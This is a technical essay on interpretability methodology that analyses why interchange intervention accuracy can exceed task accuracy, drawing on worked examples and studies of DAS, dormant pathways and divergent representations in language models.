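A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. Suppose a network can work out the answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. It will be right 85% of the time, and about 18% of the inputs that pass the filter will be guesses (15 of every 85). An algorithm for solving the task doesn't describe how the network answered the guessed inputs, so these inputs can lower the IIA even if the hypothesis is right about all the others.

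The filtered score may cover only a small part of the task. Gemma-2-2B answered 65% of Mueller and colleagues' addition problems correctly. If its mistakes on the base and source inputs were independent, it would get both right in only 42% of random pairs. Even for those pairs, a 100% ceiling is a poor guide to the score to expect. Llama-3.1-8B was 96% accurate at addition, yet after filtering, the best IIA any method reached for the carry variable was 65%.

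## Scores above task accuracy that come from what is counted

Alpaca's best IIA for Left Boundary was 0.90, although the model answered 85% of ordinary prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues write that IIA can exceed task accuracy when interventions "put the model in a better state", but they don't test this. In Wu's tutorial on the same hypothesis, IIA was 0.96 and task accuracy was 0.92. *Whose Effect Is It?* quotes Sutter and colleagues as saying that linear alignments sometimes score above the network's accuracy.

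Chance could explain part of the gap. The task accuracy is precise, because Wu and colleagues measured it more than 300 times on 1,000 prompts each. The IIA is less precise, and choosing the best of many sites and seeds could by itself raise the measured IIA to about 0.88 when the true value is 0.85.

Task accuracy and IIA are averages over different tests, and the IIA tests may be easier. So the rest of the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the network works better after a replacement.

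### A different mix of answers

Suppose a network is more accurate on No cases than on Yes cases, and that replacing its state doesn't change its accuracy on either. Its overall score then depends on the share of tests with each answer.

| Correct answer | Accuracy | Share of ordinary prompts | Share of counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| Yes | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Overall score | | 82.5% | 87.5% |

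The IIA is five points above the task accuracy, the same gap as for Left Boundary. With two answers, the gap is the difference in the share of No labels times the difference in accuracy between No and Yes, here 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If either difference is zero, there is no gap.

A researcher can detect this by calculating task accuracy separately for each answer and comparing it with the IIA on tests with the same label. In the example, both are 95% for No and 70% for Yes, so the mix of labels explains the whole gap. To compare single figures, the researcher can weight the two task accuracies by the shares of the counterfactual labels, which gives 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%.

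A breakdown by label can also change how we read a low score. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models to answer logic questions with True, False or Unknown, reaching 93% to 96% accuracy on a validation set. They then replaced the state at one word of a rule, such as "All blue things are nice", with the state from a source input, and counted how often the model gave the answer expected from the source. This IIA stayed at about 40% or higher in every layer, and they concluded that the models keep processing the word throughout. But in the last layer, the state at an earlier word can no longer affect an answer taken from the final token, so a score of 40% there can only reflect how often the expected answer matches the model's ordinary one. They don't break the score down by label, which would show which answers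 produce these matches.

We estimate that the label mix could raise Alpaca's score by at most about one point. *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* (Wu, Du and Pimentel, 2023), a tutorial on the price-tagging task, includes code that draws test pairs by first choosing the counterfactual label, Yes or No with equal probability, and then picking a base and a source that produce it. This code is for tests with two sources, but we assume that the ordinary Left Boundary tests use the same scheme. If the amounts in ordinary prompts are drawn uniformly, about 46% of those prompts have the answer Yes, compared with 50% of the test pairs. Even if Alpaca made all its mistakes on No prompts, moving from 46% to 50% Yes would raise its score only from 85% to 86%.

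### Mistakes in different steps

An intervention also changes which mistakes occur together. Suppose a network computes two intermediate values, gets each one wrong on 10% of inputs, and answers correctly only if both are right. After a replacement, one value comes from the source and the other from the base. If we draw the two inputs independently, both values are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so the IIA is 81% however often both mistakes originally occurred on the same input.

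The task accuracy does depend on how often the two mistakes occur on the same input. If they never do, 20% of inputs have a mistake and the task accuracy is 80%, slightly below the IIA. If they always do, only 10% of inputs have a mistake and the task accuracy is 90%, well above the IIA.

In general, let the error rates be e₁ and e₂, and let c be the share of inputs on which both values are wrong. Then

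task accuracy = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + c

IIA = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + e₁e₂.

The IIA is higher whenever c is less than e₁e₂, meaning that the mistakes coincide less often than they would by chance.

Equality tasks are different because two mistakes cancel out. In the hierarchical equality task of Geiger and colleagues, a network that misjudges both pairs of objects still gives the right final answer. The terms c and e₁e₂ therefore count twice, which doubles the gap.

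| Where the mistakes fall | Task accuracy, both values needed | IIA, both values needed | Task accuracy, equality | IIA, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 80% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Independently | 81% | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Always on the same input | 90% | 81% | 100% | 82% |

In the last row, the network solves the equality task perfectly even though it gets both intermediate values wrong on a tenth of the inputs. Discarding wrongly answered inputs would not remove these cases, because the network answers every input correctly. An interchange reveals them by combining a wrong value from one input with a right value from another.

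To test for this effect, a researcher needs to know how often each step fails on ordinary inputs and how often both fail together. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, made this kind of comparison for language models that classify text. They paired each original text with an edited version, then compared the share of pairs with both texts classified correctly against the product of the accuracy on originals and the accuracy on edited versions. For one model on film reviews, the product was 0.955 × 0.920 = 0.879 and the observed share was 0.877. The product and the observed share never differed by more than 0.008.

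They also measured the correlation φ between correctness on the two texts, which can be high even when that difference is small. One model's correlation was 0.55 on pairs of hate speech examples with the same label, but its share of fully correct pairs was only 0.007 above the product. The same relation holds for two steps within a network that needs both values:

IIA − task accuracy = −φ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

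A strong correlation therefore has little effect if mistakes are rare. With error rates of 10%, the square root is 0.09, so mistakes that always coincide (φ = 1) lower the IIA by nine percentage points relative to the task accuracy.

The effect is much smaller in the other direction. A network with 85% accuracy whose mistakes never coincide has e₁ + e₂ = 0.15. The product e₁e₂ is largest when both rates are 7.5%, where it adds only 0.6 percentage points, or 1.1 on an equality task. Recombining mistakes in this simple way therefore can't raise the score from 85% to 90%.

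### Combinations that are easier than real inputs

So far we have assumed that a step is equally likely to fail whatever the other value is. This is unlikely to hold for prices. Alpaca should fail more often when comparing 3.50 with a bound of 3.40 than with a bound of 8.00. Every bracket is at least 2.50 wide, so a price below the bracket is at least 2.50 below the upper bound, which makes the comparison with that bound easy. Likewise, a price above the bracket is easy to compare with the lower bound.

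An ordinary Yes prompt has no such advantage, because a price inside the bracket could be close to either bound. But an intervention can produce a Yes label from two easy comparisons, for example when the base price is below its bracket and the source price is above its own. The base then supplies "below the upper bound" and the source supplies "above the lower bound", so the label is Yes.

A rough model shows how much this could matter. Suppose Alpaca misjudges a bound only when the price is in one of the two regions next to it (inside the bracket, or outside it on that bound's side), with probability e in each. A price inside the bracket then gives two chances of a mistake, which we assume never both happen on the same prompt, and a price outside gives one. With 46% of prices inside, the error rate on ordinary prompts is 0.46 × 2e + 0.54 × e = 1.46e. Setting this equal to 0.15 gives e of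 about 0.10.

The table applies this error rate to the nine kinds of pair in Wu, Du and Pimentel's code. It assumes a perfect alignment, so a replacement transfers only the source's result for the lower-bound check.

| Base price | Source price | Label | Share of pairs | Expected IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below bracket | Inside | Yes | 12.5% | 90% |
| Below bracket | Above | Yes | 12.5% | 100% |
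| Inside | Inside | Yes | 12.5% | 81% |
| Inside | Above | Yes | 12.5% | 90% |
| Below bracket | Below | No | 10% | 90% |
| Inside | Below | No | 10% | 91% |
| Above bracket | Below | No | 10% | 99% |
| Above bracket | Inside | No | 10% | 91% |
| Above bracket | Above | No | 10% | 90% |

The weighted average is 0.91, close to the 0.90 that Wu and colleagues found. For the tutorial, which had a task accuracy of 0.92, the same calculation gives an IIA of 0.95, and the reported score was 0.96. In this model, the network makes exactly the same judgements with and without the intervention, and IIA is higher than task accuracy only because the intervention tests contain fewer difficult comparisons.

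In one row, the base price is above its bracket and the source price is below its bracket, a combination no real price can have. Either judgement is enough for the answer No, so the network fails only if it gets both wrong. These pairs make up a tenth of the tests and are very easy to pass.

The same reasoning overestimates two other scores. It predicts an IIA of about 0.96 for the prompts with a fixed bracket from 5.49 to 8.49, where Wu and colleagues found 0.94, no higher than the task accuracy, and 0.91 for Left and Right Boundary, where they found 0.86. Imperfect alignments could explain both shortfalls, since Wu and colleagues observed that aligning two variables at once lowers the scores slightly. The effect of easier combinations is large enough to produce the gap, but the calculation doesn't show that it did.

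It is also uncertain whether the original experiments drew pairs in this way. The code produces changed pairs 35% of the time, so a replacement with no effect would score about 0.60 at 85% accuracy, not the 0.50 that Wu and colleagues report for random directions. The 35% figure fits the tutorial's own results better. Directions trained at one token position and tested at another scored 0.64 there, and we would expect a replacement with no effect to score 0.63 in a model with 92% accuracy.

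To find the cause of the higher score, the researcher has to separate the pairs by the position of both prices. Comparing the scores by label is not enough, because on this model the IIA for Yes labels is 90% and the accuracy on ordinary Yes prompts is only 79%, which looks like an improvement. If easier combinations are responsible, pairs with both prices inside their brackets should score about the same as ordinary Yes prompts, while pairs with a low base price and a high source price should score close to 100%. If the intervention improves the network's state, the score should rise for the difficult pairs too.

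Another test counts the answers that each replacement corrects and the answers it breaks. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026) does this for a different intervention, adding text to a question's context. It writes the accuracy after the intervention as the original accuracy, plus the share of answers that change from wrong to right, minus the share that change from right to wrong. For IIA, this equation applies to pairs in which the variable has the same value in the base and the source, because the correct answer then stays the same.

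Suppose the accuracy on such pairs rises from 85% to 89%. The replacements might have corrected 4% of the answers and broken none, or corrected 12% and broken 8%. The second result would suggest that the replacement exchanges one set of mistakes for another. A researcher should also match the sources to the bases in difficulty, so that exchanging one judgement for another should correct about as many answers as it breaks. A clear surplus of corrections would then be evidence for the "better state" explanation.

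The remark by Wu and colleagues could be right in a weak sense even if easier combinations explain the whole gap. When Alpaca gets the comparison wrong for a base price just above the lower bound, a source price far above the bound supplies the correct result. The resulting state is better than the base's own because the source was an easier prompt.

### Scoring against fewer possible answers

Sometimes the scoring rule produces the gap. Suppose a researcher gives a network 1,000 yes-or-no prompts and takes its most likely token as the answer. The network answers 850 prompts correctly and 100 incorrectly. On the other 50, its most likely token is something else, such as "The", so its task accuracy is 85%.

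Now suppose that the right answer is more likely than the wrong one on 40 of those 50 prompts. If we compare only "Yes" and "No", the score becomes 89%. A paper that used the first rule for task accuracy and the second for IIA would report a four-point gap even if its interventions had no effect on reliability.

*Whose Effect Is It?* notes that researchers usually judge IIA by the most likely token, but its own experiments count a pair as correct if the network ranks the source's answer above the base's. When IIA exceeds task accuracy, the easiest check is to apply both rules to the network with and without the intervention. If the gap disappears when both scores use the same rule, the difference in scoring produced it.

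It also helps to report answers outside the expected set. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines a model that has to name the largest of several numbers. The study lets the model generate its answer freely after an intervention, then sorts the results into several expected answers and "other". One category covers answers that join the first digit of one number to the last digit of another. In one example, the original prompt contained 99 and 61 and the altered prompt contained 12 and 61, so the right answers were 99 and 61 respectively, but the model answered 12 after the intervention. A score that compared only the two right answers would have recorded one of them instead of 12.

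The scoring rule cannot explain the gap in Wu's tutorial. Its code takes the most likely token from the whole vocabulary both with and without the intervention, and still gives 0.96 and 0.92. A trained intervention could still reduce the number of irrelevant answers, because its training rewards the labels. Wu and colleagues do acknowledge that a rigid scoring rule or a poor method of generating answers can lower the task accuracy of a model that has the relevant internal structure.

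### The prompts that Alpaca got wrong

Wu and colleagues report their largest gap between IIA and task accuracy for 1,000 examples that Alpaca answered incorrectly. Task accuracy on this set is 0.00 because only incorrect answers were selected, but the best IIA for Left and Right Boundary was 0.71. The scores across layers and token positions also correlated at 0.84 with those from the main experiment. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism for these prompts, and suggest that it may be "narrowly missing" the correct answers.

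But 0.00 is the wrong baseline for 0.71. With two possible answers, a wrong answer to the base input matches the counterfactual label whenever that label differs from the base label. On wrongly answered bases, the model's score without an intervention is therefore the share of pairs whose labels differ. In the tutorial's code, that share is 35% overall. If the wrongly answered bases have the same mix and the right-boundary pairs follow a matching scheme, the floor is about 0.35.

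Reversing Alpaca's answer does much better, without using any information about the source. Alpaca gets every base wrong, so the reversed answer is always correct for the base. It therefore matches the label on every unchanged pair, which gives a score of about 0.65. A replacement that pushed each answer towards its opposite would come within 0.06 of the best IIA without transferring the value of either variable.

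The appendix to the study has heatmaps for this experiment but no numerical floor for the incorrectly answered prompts. The top of the colour scale is again task performance, which is 0.00 for these prompts, so the top would be below the bottom. Wu and colleagues also don't specify whether Alpaca had to get the source wrong as well as the base.

A correct hypothesis would also produce a score well above zero, because replacing the judgement about one bound removes any mistake in that judgement, however confident Alpaca was. Applying the rough model from the previous calculation to wrongly answered bases gives an expected IIA of about 0.63 for a perfect alignment. This is slightly lower than the score from reversing every answer, so an IIA near these values could come from either a correct hypothesis or reversed answers.

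The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so a higher or lower floor wouldn't create the similarity by itself. The correlation suggests that the same layers and tokens influence the answer whether Alpaca is right or wrong. This fits with a shared mechanism, but the same layers and tokens could also matter if Alpaca combined the information there differently when it is wrong.

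Zero is a suitable baseline in one earlier study. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) examines sentences for which a language model preferred the wrong form of a verb. The intervention changed the model's state along a few directions so that the model would treat the verb as outside a relative clause, where it actually was. This made the model prefer the correct form in up to 30% of the cases. The desired output is always the correct form, which the model never preferred in these sentences without the intervention, so its baseline score is zero. Judging whether the intervention improves the model overall would also require counting how many correct answers it makes wrong.

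The same study also measures the probability of an error, because this can change even when the preferred form does not. A researcher could similarly test whether Alpaca narrowly misses its answers by comparing, before any intervention, the log odds of Yes against No on the prompts it gets wrong and on those it gets right. If Alpaca narrowly misses, Yes and No should be almost equally likely on the prompts it gets wrong. If it strongly prefers the wrong answer on those prompts, the suggestion that it narrowly misses is false, whatever the IIA is.

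## Scores above task accuracy that come from a trained intervention

The label mix, easier combinations and a looser scoring rule can all raise IIA above task accuracy without changing the network's judgements. A trained intervention can also raise the score by pushing the output further than the network's own states do. DAS can find a part of the state whose replacement has a larger effect than replacing the whole state, and this larger effect corrects some of the network's wrong answers.

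### How a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In the AND network, let the base be (0, 1), the source be (1, 1), and the log odds of True be H1 + H2 − 1. Replacing H1 raises the log odds by 0.45, replacing H2 raises them by 0.05, and replacing both raises them by 0.50. The effects add up because the log odds are the sum of H1 and H2 minus a constant.

In a larger network the effects add up only to first order, meaning that we treat the output as a straight-line function of the state. This is a good approximation when the state changes little. Let Δ (delta) be the source state minus the base state. Let w be the gradient, which gives the change in log odds per unit change in each number of the state. Then

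effect of replacing the whole state = w · Δ

effect of replacing one direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ),

where d has length 1, and the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. If we split the state into directions at right angles to one another, their effects add up to w · Δ. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output back.

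This can happen with a vector of only two numbers. Suppose the log odds depend only on the first number, so w = (1, 0), and the source differs from the base by Δ = (1, 2).

| What we replace | Change in the state | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 2) | 1 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The second number | (0, 2) | 0 |
| The direction (0.85, 0.53) | (1.618, 1) | 1.618 |
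| Everything except that direction | (−0.618, 1) | −0.618 |

The second number has no effect on the output, but it differs a lot between the two inputs. The tilted direction mixes the two numbers, so this difference also raises the first. The first number rises by 1.618, although it is only 1 higher in the source than in the base. Replacing the rest of the state as well would lower the first number by 0.618.

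No other direction does better here. The largest effect of a single direction is

½ (w · Δ + |w| |Δ|) = ½ (1 + √5) = 1.618,

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the two vectors. The best direction lies halfway between them. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and θ is less than 90 degrees, the best direction has ½ (1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. The two are equal only when w and Δ point the same way, and the ratio grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

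### From a larger effect to a higher score

Suppose the log odds of the counterfactual label against the base's answer start at −1.3. Replacing the whole state raises them to −0.3, so the network still gives the wrong answer, but replacing the tilted direction raises them to +0.318, which makes the answer correct.

If the site is the last state before the output and the label is the correct answer to the source, the value of −0.3 means that the network gets the source wrong. The trained part then gives a correct answer that the network does not.

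Now take four pairs with the same Δ and different starting points.

| Starting log odds | After replacing the whole state | After replacing the tilted direction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.118 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.718 |
| −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.318 |
| −1.7 | −0.7 | −0.082 |
| Share correct | 50% | 75% |

The tilted direction corrects every pair that starts between −1.618 and −1 by enlarging the difference between the two inputs. In the third pair, the network's output favours the base's answer on both inputs, but less strongly on the source. That difference has the right sign, so enlarging it moves the output past zero. On a pair where the source moved the log odds the wrong way, the same direction could enlarge the mistake.

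Training with cross-entropy favours such directions. In the third pair, if there are only two possible answers, the label's probability is 43% after replacing the whole state and 58% after replacing the tilted direction, so the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.55. In the first pair, where both replacements give the right answer, the loss still falls from 0.47 to 0.28. The loss keeps falling as the label's probability rises to 1, which may be well above the network's confidence on the source.

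Sutter and colleagues suggest that a linear alignment scoring above the network's accuracy may "learn the task". The two-number example shows that the alignment may need to learn only one direction, which enlarges a difference already present in the states and contains no procedure for solving the task.

### Measurements in fourteen models

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz compared trained directions with whole-state patching in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks include grammatical agreement, film-review sentiment, facts about cities, and indirect object identification. They kept 1,168 model-task combinations with enough test pairs and a clear effect of the input.

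For each combination, they trained DAS twice to find one direction in the last state before the output, once with cross-entropy and once with a squared error that is smallest when the direction has the same effect on each pair as the whole state. Both versions started from the same random directions, so any difference between them must come from the objective.

The next table gives the range of median results across models. An effect of 1 means the intervention changes the log odds as much as whole-state patching does. An intervention counts as correct if it makes the source's answer more likely than the base's.

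| What they replaced | Effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| One direction, trained with cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| One direction, trained with squared error | Close to 1 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

All three interventions use the same pairs, labels and scoring rule, so differences in what is counted cannot explain the higher accuracy of cross-entropy DAS. At this site, the accuracy of whole-state patching is the network's accuracy on the sources, so the cross-entropy DAS scores are above task accuracy in the strict sense.

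The squared-error direction is less accurate than the whole state, even though its average effect is about the same. The same direction is used for every pair, so its effect is probably too small on some pairs and too large on others, and only effects that are too small reduce accuracy. A comparison based on accuracy alone would rank this direction last, although its effect is the closer of the two to what the network produces.

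Cross-entropy DAS had a clearly larger effect than the whole-state intervention in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. Of those 1,103, its accuracy was significantly higher in 555 and significantly lower in 13. In 317, both interventions got every test pair right. In the remaining 218, at least one intervention made mistakes, but their accuracies did not differ significantly.

Accuracy does not reflect the larger effect in the 317 perfect ties, because raising the log odds from 0.5 to 1.118 does not raise the score. When whole-state patching already gets every pair right, a direction with three times the effect can only match it. So if a network is 100% accurate on the sources, an IIA of 100% at this site is compatible with a direction that moves the output much further than the network does.

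The geometry of the states explains the size of the effects. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change of the state was 79.7 degrees, so less than a fifth of the length of that change lies along the direction that affects the answer. By the formula above, the best direction at this angle would have 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. Excluding Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits, the angle calculated from the training pairs predicted the largest effect of any single direction with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

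Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether DAS scores higher than swapping the whole state because it changes the subject's number without changing the noun. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the subject changes from, say, "senators" to "minister", so swapping the whole state also brings in a new noun, which might counteract the change in number. When the pairs differed only in number, as "senators" and "senator" do, intervening on the trained direction still had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in all 84 combinations.

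The effect also persisted on new examples. On new sentence templates for indirect object identification with two names, the direction scored higher than the whole state in all 13 combinations tested. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction or came from a different kind of template, so a more demanding test of generalisation can detect some of it.

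### Attention inside the network

A replacement made earlier in a network can also change how later layers use the site. In one test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" was paired with a version that replaced "sweet" and "cherished" with "vile" and "hated". Replacing the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had about 10% of the effect of changing the entire input, while replacing one trained direction there had 86%.

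The trained direction made the last token attend more to the verb, and this change in attention accounted for most of the difference. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention pattern fixed, the direction's effect fell to 0.09, about the same as the effect of the whole state.

They repeated the comparison at 18,221 sites in six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 sites, and its accuracy was also significantly higher at 8,800 of these. Median accuracy across the 16,489 sites was 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for whole-state patching. At 4,300 of the 18,221 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. These DAS effects were usually small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

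Alpaca's best IIA of 0.90 for Left Boundary may be partly due to the same overshoot, since DAS trains on the counterfactual labels there too. Whole-state patching does not give a direct comparison because the labels combine information from the base and the source. The test on difficult pairs, which distinguishes easier combinations from a real improvement, would also detect an overshoot.

### Dormant pathways

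Intervening on a trained direction can produce the predicted answer through a part of the network that does not affect the output on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They explain it with a network that takes a number x, stores it as the state (x, 0, x), and outputs the third number plus twice the second, which equals x for every input.

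With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, replacing the third number gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. Replacing the direction halfway between the first two axes instead gives the state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The output is the same even though the first number is disconnected, since it never affects the output, and the second is dormant, since it is 0 for every input. The difference between the base and the source in the first number makes the second number nonzero when the direction is replaced.

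Both interventions succeed for every base and source, so IIA cannot distinguish them. The size of the effect cannot distinguish them either, because replacing the whole state also gives 5.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification. The correct completion of "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" is "Mary". If the first two names are swapped, the answer is still "Mary" but its position changes. The variable under test is the position of the repeated name. Taking its value from the swapped sentence should make the model pick the name in the wrong position and answer "John".

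They trained one direction in the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. They trained another in the neuron activations of the layer 8 multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The table shows how far the log odds of the correct name fell, as a percentage of their original value. If the fall exceeds 100%, the log odds favor the wrong name on average, as the hypothesis predicts.

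| What they replaced, at the last token | Fall in log odds | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The trained direction in the residual stream scores 20 percentage points higher than the whole state, but Makelov and colleagues judge it "faithful to the model's computation to a high degree" rather than an illusion. Accuracy was still 63.1% after they removed the part of the direction that the name-copying attention heads cannot pick up. The direction was also close to the one those heads are most sensitive to. A score above that of the whole state therefore doesn't prove that an intervention uses a dormant pathway.

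Their example of an illusion is the direction in the MLP. Removing the disconnected part of this direction eliminated most of its effect, and replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer. If the effects are additive, the rest of the MLP moved the log odds back by about 55 percentage points, compared with 17 for the rest of the residual stream.

### Illusion or real structure

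In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure", a real fact about how the network's weights are arranged, but they also argue that the evidence for such cases is weak.

One of their objections is that the test that removes the disconnected part seems to reject the right answer. They apply it to the third number in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the one that really carries x. This direction also has a disconnected part, and without it the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

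That result depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for replacing a direction requires, the output reaches 5. They state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. The illusory direction also reaches 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on the state only through the direction (0, 2, 1). The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions.

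Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by log odds, which can shift without changing the model's answer. They read an interchange accuracy of about 4% as a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues respond in their own paper that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the prediction.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a further experiment, on facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction can overfit, and it supports only the hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer.

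Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the result in GPT-2 Small's MLP, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which cannot contain anything the model learned about the position of names.

The two groups agree more than their wording suggests. In their own run, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the name. The remaining disagreement depends on what one wants to know. An effect through a dormant pathway does show what the network can be made to do, but it is misleading when IIA is used, as it usually is, as evidence for the algorithm a network runs on ordinary inputs.

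### States that no input produces

A dormant pathway matters only if the intervention creates a state outside the network's usual range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this happens easily. Suppose the states for one class of inputs fill a circle. If we take the first coordinate from its rightmost point and the second from its topmost point, the new state lies √2 times the radius from the centre, outside the circle. Only rectangles lined up with the axes, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, avoid this. Grant and colleagues also found that Boundless DAS moved Alpaca's states away from their natural distribution.

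A state that no input produces doesn't necessarily spoil the experiment. In the AND network, (0.45, 0.50) is such a state, yet it showed that the network doesn't combine p and q as the hypothesis says. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Whether a divergence does harm also depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

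Grant and colleagues illustrate a pernicious divergence with a network that has three hidden units and sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. The network answers A if any unit is active. Inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and no input of either class activates the third. They add the average difference between the classes to each class B state. Both possible B states now produce the answer A, but one does so only through the third unit. An accuracy score would count both as successes.

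The overshoot at the state just before the output does not require a hidden pathway of this kind. Only a final rescaling and the conversion into logits follow that state, so there are no later units to activate.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training to reduce divergence. The penalty pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values of the variables. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone cut the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed at about 0.998. A high IIA was therefore not enough to tell how unnatural the patched states were. Alignments with less divergence also tended to work better on classes outside their training data. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that the intervention avoids hidden pathways.

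### Planted pathways

In most networks, nobody knows which successful interventions rely on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every ordinary prompt in the experiment, so they don't change the models' answers to those prompts. If an intervention succeeds with the pathways on and fails with them off, it produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

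Liu and Chen trained DAS on a task where the model has to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The models contained planted pathways that drove individual units outside their normal range. In 81% to 100% of the cases where DAS succeeded, these pathways supplied more than half of the margin in favour of the answer. DAS often succeeded even when Liu and Chen kept it from using the directions that carried the genuine variable, and those successes also came mostly through the planted pathways.

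On the same task, Liu and Chen tested whether an intervention's distance from natural states could pick out the successes that came from a planted pathway. Two common measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The misleading interventions therefore tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did.

A better method was to limit the later units to their range on ordinary inputs and measure how much of the effect disappeared. Liu and Chen applied it to the original models, without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when DAS acted on the last token and could not use the main directions of the state.

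Hidden pathways of this kind therefore seem rare in some models, but training can exploit them where they exist. The low figures do not rule out other kinds of pathway, because the check can miss them. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept every unit within its normal range and changed only the combination of values, the same check scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models, often little better than chance.

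## Reading and comparing reported scores

In the price-tagging study of Wu and colleagues, Left Boundary scored 0.90 over a random-direction floor of about 0.50, and Bracket Identity scored 0.72 over a floor of about 0.60. To compare scores with different floors, we can work out how far each one lies along the way from its floor to its ceiling:

rescaled IIA = (IIA − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A result of 0 means the alignment did no better than the floor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. Wu and colleagues coloured their heatmaps with this formula, using Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85 as the ceiling. For Bracket Identity, the formula gives (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.48.

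The table repeats the calculation with other choices. The floor of 0.66 comes from always giving the most common label, and the floor of 0.69 comes from the search in the untrained LLaMA.

| High-level model | IIA | Random-direction floor | Floor 0.66 | Floor 0.69 | Random-direction floor, ceiling 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.72 |
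| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Rescaling makes the difference between the hypotheses easier to see. Bracket Identity's raw score is 80% of Left Boundary's, but its rescaled score is only 42% of Left Boundary's. Rescaling can also reverse a ranking. With a ceiling of 1.00, an IIA of 0.85 over a floor of 0.82 rescales to 0.17, while an IIA of 0.80 over a floor of 0.50 rescales to 0.60.

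### Where rescaling fails

Left Boundary's rescaled score of 1.14 shows only that task accuracy was not an upper bound, not that Alpaca implements 114% of the algorithm. When a score is above the ceiling, the formula also responds to the floor in the wrong direction. Raising the floor from 0.50 to 0.69 should make a score of 0.90 less impressive, but its rescaled value rises from 1.14 to 1.31.

A ceiling of 1.00 avoids both problems. But if the network makes mistakes, even a correct hypothesis will usually score below 1.00, so a paper still has to report the task accuracy alongside the result.

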